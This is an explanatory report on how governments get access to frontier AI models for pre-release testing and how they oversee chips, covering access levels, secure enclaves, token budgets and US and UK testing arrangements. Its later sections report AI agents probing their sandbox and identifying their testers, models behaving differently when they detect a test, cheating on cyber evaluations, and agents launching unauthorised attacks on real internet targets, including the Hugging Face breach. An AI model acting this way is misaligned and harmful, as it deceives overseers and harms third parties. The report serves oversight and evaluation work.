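# How governments gain access to frontier AI models for testing, and how they oversee computing power

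## What are governments and AI developers trying to arrange?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models and own or rent most of the chips that train them. Since 2023 governments, led by the United States and Britain, have tried to examine the models before release and track where the chips go. Their main worry is national security. A model that can find software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and one that can guide a laboratory scientist may also guide someone who wants a weapon. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that officials would rather learn of such abilities before a model reaches the market.

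Most arrangements so far are voluntary, including the accord on AI that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that many industry leaders now see a role for governments in supervising AI development, but that it remains unclear how this would work or how much oversight the companies would accept.

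### How developers make and release a model

Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. The review divides this work into six stages. The UK government commissioned the review and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

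Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which takes a great deal of compute (computing power, or the chips that supply it). The model is a network of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training software runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. The result is a file containing the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

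In the third stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples, human ratings of its answers, or math and coding problems whose solutions software can check. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question.

Engineers then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Model safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get a model to do. Some come from post-training and some from the product around the model. The difference matters to testers because a developer can switch off a filter for an evaluation, but removing a trained refusal usually takes a different version of the weights.

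Release is the fifth stage. With hosted access, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. In the sixth stage, the developer watches how people use the system and updates it.

A government could inspect AI development at any of these points. Before training starts there is no model to test, but there are chip orders, data centres, power connections and rental contracts to examine. During training, hardly anyone outside the company sees anything. Most government testing takes place shortly before release, because the model is then complete and the public does not yet have it. This testing is called pre-deployment evaluation. After a hosted release the developer can still tighten a filter or close an account, but it cannot do so after an open-weight release. The *International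 AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall the weights, and that users can more easily remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors it.

Testing just before release also misses the period when companies are already using new models internally, and the same review found that the public and officials know especially little about this use. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A government evaluation in the last weeks before release would probably have come too late to prevent it.

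### Who holds what

The developer has the model and its weights, its training records, the staff who know how to get the most out of it, and the compute to run it at scale. Governments have little of this, but they have classified knowledge of threats, secure buildings and networks for handling it, and the legal power to license, forbid and punish.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff can ask the model thousands of questions and grade the answers against textbooks, but they may not be able to tell which answers matter. The textbook steps may be the easy ones, and past weapons programmes may have failed at a mundane production step that only intelligence analysts know about. Those analysts know what to ask, but if they have access only to the public product, then when it refuses to answer they learn about its filter and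 not much about the model underneath.

Governments can learn something with public access alone. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four public chatbots in spring 2026 and got past the safeguards of all four, though the office agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the products. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but it is a poor way to find the upper limit of what a model can do.

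Developers also lack some of the knowledge they need to protect their weights from theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and notes that companies lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. Private testing firms may not be able to fill this gap. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He sponsors the American AI Security Act, a bill that would make such reviews compulsory, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his point about clearances is hard to dispute where the relevant knowledge is secret.

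So developers give governments access to their models, and governments share what their tests find. In the United States, the government's main point of contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and their agreements with CAISI allow evaluators from across the government to test models in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends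 report factsheet* (2025).

The developer gets expert findings that it could not easily buy, in time to act on them. The state gets an early view of upcoming models, and may also get a head start for cyber defenders. For example, the US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for "trusted partners", organisations that receive a powerful model early to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

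Governments and developers still have different interests. Developers have commercial reasons to keep information private, and competition can push them to put speed ahead of caution. Intelligence agencies also tend to be secretive. Even a well-run joint test has limits, because a model's performance before release does not reliably predict what it will do in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evaluation gap, and adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

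### Six features that describe any arrangement

Testing agreements, executive orders and draft laws in this field look different on paper, but six features are enough to compare them: what triggers the arrangement, how deep the access goes, when access is given, who may see the results, what happens after a bad result, and who pays.

Rules differ in how they determine which models they cover. Under Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, determines that its cyber skills pass a classified threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices, and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Some other rules count training compute directly.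 Ability is a better measure of danger than training cost, but somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. Cost is known earlier. Revenue is known later, and a new system has none from the previous year, so the bill, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would seem not to cover such a system at launch.

Depth of access, or access level, ranges from only asking the model questions and seeing its answers (black-box access) to examining its weights and internal workings (white-box access). Access to a version of the model without its safeguards falls between the two. Access can also include documents; under the American AI Security Act, for example, developers would have to give the NSA information about training, safety tests and deployment plans as well as the model.

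Governments and developers are trying to settle when testers get access to a model and for how long. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which can happen well before public release. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would allow 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before a model's first release and again after a substantial modification. A fixed window protects the developer from open-ended delay, but it also limits what testers can try, which matters more as models become harder to measure.

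Test results may go to the developer alone, to other agencies, to allied governments or to everyone. UK AISI shares its findings with companies, national security partners and international counterparts, and it has published a general overview of two years of testing. The American arrangement is more closed. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary framework it finalised in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There is a decent case for keeping test questions secret, since publishing them would tell attackers what to try and let developers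 train their models to pass, but it is a much weaker case against review by a second group with security clearances.

A bad test result may lead only to discussion. In Britain, the findings help companies decide how to deploy a model and what to fix. Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release. The American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The AI Kill Switch Act would go furthest, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

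Testing requires funding for testers, secure rooms and compute. Executive Order 14409 depends on appropriations from Congress. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that under the September accord the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient with it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluations instead, because their funding agreements restrict outside work and they do not rely on developers' money. It concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources.

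### The model and the compute behind it

All six features apply to compute as well as to models, but overseeing compute is a separate task from overseeing models. In the United States, CAISI's evaluators study models, while export-control officials in another part of the Commerce Department decide where advanced chips may go.

Testing a finished model is the direct way to find out what it can do, but a government can test only a model it knows about, and only if the owner cooperates or has published the weights. This may rule out models from secretive or foreign developers. Chips are easier to find and count because they are physical goods that fill large buildings and draw a lot of power. Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026 showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*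 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Oversight of chips can also start earlier, since a large training run needs its data centre months before there is a model to test.

The number of chips a developer has does not show what its models can do, and a capable model does not always require many chips. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips through overseas data centres, and that the Commerce Department addressed this loophole with an interim rule in November 2026.

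A government that only tests models can miss developers who never come forward. Monitoring computing power may show that someone is building a large system, but not whether it is dangerous. Overseeing compute also gives governments a power that testing does not, because they can stop a developer from buying chips but cannot take back a model that others have already copied.

### Outline of dates

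- 2023: governments meet at the AI Safety Summit in the UK; Britain and the United States found the first government AI safety institutes.
- 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic enter the first testing partnerships with the US institute.
- June 2025: the Trump administration renames the US institute CAISI, which a year later still has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
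- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- Early August 2026: the White House finalises its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports.
- September 2026: six companies sign the AI accord with President Trump.
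- 25 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wants to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI does.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department issues its interim rule on computing power rented through overseas data centres.
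- 3 December 2026: the White House and the accord's signatories set dates for auditors and for minimum internal controls, the latter by 31 January 2027.

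## What access does a government evaluator need, and how can it be given securely?

An evaluator can test a chatbot's refusals with a customer account, but needs the developer's help to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Each further kind of access creates some risk for the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how far the evaluator can see into the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator has. These parts depend on one another. For example, an evaluator with only a few days would struggle to get through detailed training records.

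### From the public interface to the weights

The table below lists types of access from shallowest to deepest. Visible reasoning is the reasoning steps that many models write out before they answer, which developers often hide from customers or summarise for them. Further training, or fine-tuning, is post-training that the evaluator carries out. The internal workings include activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a particular input, and gradients show how small changes to those numbers or to the weights would alter the output.

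| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the product's safeguards stop an ordinary user | What the model could do without them, and anything at all before release | Little that any customer could not do already, though someone can train a copy on enough of the answers |
| Model with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model will do for someone who gets past its protections | Whether those protections work, and whether better prompts or further training would bring out more | Misuse by a tester, or by a thief with the tester's password |
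| Visible reasoning | Whether the model failed at a task or declined it, and whether it mentions a test | Whether the written reasoning matches what produced the answer | Rivals could learn how the model works through problems and train on the text |
| Further training | What a determined attacker could get from the model after altering it | How much effort real attackers would make; a failed attempt does not prove that the ability is absent | Tampering, and leaks of the examples and tricks that worked |
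| Internal workings | Weaknesses and hidden behaviour that questions alone miss | What a pattern inside the network means, which researchers often cannot settle | Clues to the design, and in some cases enough to reconstruct parts of the model |
| Weights | Any test of the model itself, on the evaluator's own machines and out of the developer's sight | How the finished product behaves with its filters and tools, and how the developer trained the model | Permanent loss of control if a copy escapes |

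For national security work, testers generally need at least a version of the model with reduced safeguards, because they learn little about the underlying model when the public product refuses a request. Customer accounts also have rate limits, which can stop testers from collecting enough answers for a reliable estimate.

Even with the safeguards removed, testers can miss some of what a model can do, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. The results also depend on how good the testers are at elicitation, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. Deeper access makes the results depend less on luck. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who can only read answers would probably see no dangerous ones in 1,000 tries. If the tester can also see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, far fewer runs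 may be enough to estimate the rate. However, Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

Letting evaluators train the model further matters most when the developer plans to publish the weights or allows customers to fine-tune the model, because other people will then be able to train it too. It also matters if a government takes the risk of theft seriously, since a thief with the weights can train the model on anything.

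A government can answer most of its questions about a model without holding the weights. The developer can run the evaluator's tools on its own servers and send back the measurements, and Charnock and colleagues think this would reduce much of the risk of even very deep access. The best argument for handing over the weights is that a government may not want the developer to see its questions.

Developers' documents can help a tester avoid wrong conclusions. If the developer discloses how much of the training data dealt with virology, for example, the tester has some idea where to look. Internal test results can show that the company's staff got a higher score with a better method. Developers sometimes share much less. OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than nothing, but a tester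 cannot check such a statement without seeing the results.

### The RUSI framework

Fear of leaks is one of the main reasons developers give outside testers less access than they ask for. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) tries to identify which leaks each kind of access could cause. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper, and Google supported the project. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025, covering in turn how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, the risks of particular tests and types of access, and remedies. Through the workshops and individual consultations, 39 experts contributed from AI developers, testing organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society. Participants commented on drafts between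 workshops and reviewed the paper in early 2026.

Hurel and colleagues' main product is an Access–Risk Matrix, which pairs types of access with dangers. The types of access are asking the model questions, reading its internals, altering them, and seeing its configuration, training data, test results, connected tools or computing infrastructure. The dangers include theft of the model, theft of the know-how to rebuild it, tampering, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test. A combination is rated high if the access is the main means of the attack, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

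The ability to alter a model is rated the riskiest type of access, with high ratings for tampering, bypass, lingering access and use of the model as a weapon. The ability to read a model's internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Black-box access, which only lets evaluators question the model, is among the safest types overall, but it is still rated high for bypass and medium for theft, because a patient adversary can train a copy on the answers. A developer that offers only black-box access therefore still has to protect the accounts and shut them down on time.

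These ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents in the paper did not involve outside evaluation. The closest is the leak of LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The whole model, including the weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. The paper is also not fully consistent, since one table lists stolen passwords as a danger of giving testers connected tools, but the matrix marks the same combination as not applicable.

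A bigger limit here is that the paper covers testing companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. The technical dangers are probably much the same whoever has access, but the remedies may differ. A clause that stops the tester from competing with the developer makes little sense for an agency that doesn't sell models. But a government tester is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

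The paper lists controls for each danger. Developers would provide most of the technical ones, such as hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically, and test environments that block file exports. Developers and testers would share responsibility for most of the others, such as staff screening, session logs, a security check of the tester before access begins, and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours.

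The main recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The summary also calls for common names for access levels, common standards for secure access, and regular revision as experience accumulates. Published papers already use the names differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to a model's full reasoning as black-box, because the tester still sees only text, while Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but classify it as grey-box. Two parties could therefore sign an agreement on "black-box access" and expect different things.

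### Keeping both the model and the test secret

The simplest protection is to keep the model's weights where they are and have testers work at the developer's site or send their tests to its servers through a restricted interface. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already admit outside inspectors under similar rules, with reading rooms for documents, escorts, background checks, and logs of who opened which file. These measures take staff time, and the same researchers warn that a developer may have nobody with the right experience to spare.

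On-site testing protects the developer much better than the evaluator. A government's test questions may draw on secret intelligence, and even ordinary ones can lose their value once the developer has seen them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, argues that current methods give both sides too little protection, and the evaluator less than the developer.

A government can instead run the test in a classified room with vetted staff, which CAISI's agreements allow. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes another programme, in which developers voluntarily submit models to NIST for testing on hidden data. If such a test means putting a copy of the weights on government machines, the risk of theft shifts to the developer. A classified room also makes it harder for the developer's engineers, who know best how to run the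 model, to help, because they need security clearances too.

A newer method tries to protect both the developer's model weights and the tester's questions with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. Each side loads its data in encrypted form. Both approve the program that will process the data, and the hardware supplies cryptographic evidence that it is running that program. Only the results that both sides agreed to release should leave the enclave.

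CAISI has begun to look into such methods. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), released on 27 March, describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data its owners don't want to share. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards and best practice.

OpenMined tried secure enclaves with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on Nvidia H100 chips that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own. The test questions were also public, so the test didn't put either party's secrets at risk.

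In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

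This is encouraging, but it was an easy case because Flash-Lite is a lightweight model and the tests were sets of prompts. A test in which a model works for hours with tools and a network would be harder to isolate. The enclaves also ran in Google's cloud, so the testers relied on machines operated by the company whose model they were testing. Charnock and colleagues cautioned in January 2026 that enclaves still needed all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools had to become more efficient before anyone could rely on them for large computations.

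Hiding test questions from the developer also conflicts with RUSI's controls. Hurel and colleagues want session logs and reviews of query patterns to catch theft. A developer that cannot see the questions cannot review the query patterns, so the government would have to monitor its own testers, and the developer would have to trust it to do so.

### Time, running budget and number of attempts

Even testers with excellent access can get poor results if they have too little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can seldom build new ones or repeat a surprising result. A longer window may delay the release, and if the developer keeps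 working on the model during testing, customers may get a different version from the one the testers saw.

Evaluators need enough computing power as well as enough time. Many tests now involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, and evaluators limit how many tokens (fragments of words) an agent may read and write. UK AISI explains that these limits keep tests affordable and comparable. Until recently they did little harm, because many models got stuck early and higher limits mostly made the tests more expensive.

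*More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from UK AISI, describes running the same tests with token budgets from low to very high. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Another test simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

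Tasks that take a person longer also tend to take an agent more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI fits a curve in which doubling the human time raises the tokens needed by roughly 60% to 100%. The briefing's own round figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) climb faster than that, and the technical paper had not yet been published, so the direction of the relationship is more reliable than the exact rate.

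The token budget has a large effect on headline results. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend in task length over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that fixed budgets increasingly understate what models can do, and recommends comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

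More compute does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical tests, every model's score levelled off within its usual compute budget. UK AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack. Cyber ability, the main concern of current US policy, is thus one of the areas where tests with a small budget most understate what a model can do. If a government ties a legal duty to a test score, it also has to fix the budget, or the same model could score above or below the threshold. A sensible budget is probably the amount of compute a serious attacker could afford, which grows as prices fall.

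The number of attempts matters too. UK AISI saw one model finish the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is too few attempts to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur roughly one time in 40 if the chance were about 7%, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were about 65%.

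With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%. At 30 million tokens per attempt, 100 attempts would use 3 billion tokens instead of 300 million. Ten attempts are also too few to rank this model against one that succeeded six times. Even no successes in ten attempts would be weak evidence that a model can't do the task, since that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

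For a security agency, it may be enough to know that the model can do the task at all, which three successes show. An attacker can keep trying, and even at a 7% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts give about even odds of at least one success.

### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would anywhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model may recognise a test from invented company names, an oddly tidy computer system or a question that nobody would ask in real life. A test can also reveal who is running it. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software). Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI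 by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

If a model detects that it is being tested, the effect on the result depends on what the test measures. In a test of conduct, such as whether a model deceives its users, a good score may show only that the model behaves well when it detects a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. In a test of ability, a model could hold back, which would make its score a lower limit on what it can do.

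A success is stronger evidence of a model's capability than a failure, but it can still mislead because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run as well as its score. Visible reasoning helps because a model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, though a model that doesn't write this may still suspect one. More realistic tests also help, but a realistic cyber test can require a live internet connection.

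### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI test ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, and UK AISI had a similar incident later that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters off to learn what they could do in the wrong hands.

In 10 of 122 attempts at cyber challenges, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 such actions, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its filters against cyber misuse, took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The incident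 lasted from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm, according to its technical report, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute still treats the matter as a serious security incident.

It is unclear from the technical report how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. If it did not, this is the reverse of the usual worry that models will recognise tests. An agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse.

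On 1 October, UK AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and said that work remained. In September, it had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This makes it hard to attribute the July incident to a peculiarity of one company's model. Evaluators can cut off an agent's internet access, but then they learn less about what it would do with that access. A full simulation of the internet is safer than real access, but it takes work to build and may be easier for a model to recognise.

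Developers can also stop external testing. Anthropic reported in August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations from 23 July, though this apparently did not apply to every outside tester immediately, since UK AISI was running Mythos 5 two days later. A developer may have good safety reasons to stop tests, and the events of that July make it hard to argue that every test should go ahead. But while testing is stopped, outside evaluators learn little about any new cyber abilities, and where access is voluntary they cannot require the developer to restore it.

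## How do the voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain work?

No statute in the United States or Britain required Anthropic to let government testers back in when it stopped outside cyber evaluations in July 2026. Both countries depend on arrangements that developers can decline. In Britain, UK AISI deals with the developers. The United States has three arrangements: CAISI's agreements with individual developers, a framework for testing hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, and the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to check their own models more thoroughly.

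### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

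CAISI expanded its coverage on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. It could do this without Congress because the agreements did not rest on a statute. CAISI still had no permanent legal basis in mid-2026, so a later secretary could presumably change its role again.

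By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet available to the public. The tests require expertise that a standards institute is unlikely to have, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. CAISI therefore convenes experts from several agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Evaluators from these agencies can join the tests, including classified ones, and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

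The announcement does not include the text of the agreements, the names of the models or any results, so outsiders cannot tell how long CAISI gets with a model, whether it can look inside it, or whether a company can withdraw during a test. The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret, because it seems to include tests of models already on sale and because a single evaluation could mean an afternoon of standard questions or a month of work by specialists.

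NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a follow-up to a bad result. CAISI can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer decides what to do about it.

### Executive Order 14409

Earlier drafts of the executive order behind the second American arrangement would have set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a version with 30 days.

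Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Section 2 sets deadlines for agencies to protect government networks and creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate. The order deals with early access because the government wants defenders to have a new model first.

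Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, assigns model testing to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gives them 60 days to finish the design. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

Clause (a) creates a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross it and so become covered frontier models. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement. Critics object to the NSA both setting the standard and judging models against it. The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn exactly why its model did or did not cross the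 threshold.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, which cover national security risks more broadly.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development passes the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks.

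Under clause (c), the section cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. But the clause applies only to that section and does not cancel the government's powers under other laws. In June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

Under its general provisions, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would therefore have to rely on a contract or some other law.

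### How a model would pass through the order

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Heron, and its own tests suggest that Heron is unusually good at breaking into networks. The developer asks the government whether Heron passes the threshold. Someone must then run the classified benchmark, so the government needs some access to Heron before the NSA director can designate it. The order provides for this access only vaguely, and the 30-day limit applies to access after designation. The preliminary testing could therefore take a day or a month, depending on what the developer agrees to.

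If Heron falls below the threshold, the process ends. If it reaches the threshold, the developer and the government choose some trusted partners, perhaps a bank, an electricity company and a maker of widely used software. The developer plans to give them Heron on 1 June, so government testers can have access no earlier than 2 May. From 1 June, the partners use Heron to look for flaws in their own systems, and the clearinghouse can help coordinate repairs. The developer releases Heron to the public on 15 July.

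In this example, the government's 30-day access begins 74 days before the public release. Many reports give the period as 30 days before public release, including an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) about vetting "for up to a month before their public release". That is right only if the developer releases the model to its partners and the public on the same day. The order allows this because it sets no minimum gap between the two releases, but the partners would then get no head start.

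Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer could offer the government five days, or none, and still comply with the order. It is unclear how the period would work for a developer with no trusted partners, such as one that publishes its weights. If the testers found on 20 May that Heron could disable a power grid, they could warn the developer and ask it to wait, but section 3 would give them no power to stop the release.

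### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, a White House official told the news site Semafor. Two days later, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official had given no immediate details of how the government would measure models or report the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. If it does, it may have changed less for the largest developers than its secrecy suggests.

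Secrecy probably affects smaller developers more. A company that did not attend the briefing has to decide whether to volunteer without having read the terms. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Leaving them out is a strange choice for a security programme, since open-weight models most deserve careful review before release.

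In September, CBS News found no indication of when the framework might be published, and it was apparently still unpublished in mid-November. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. What the public knows comes from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". He did not have to say whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, or what the testers found.

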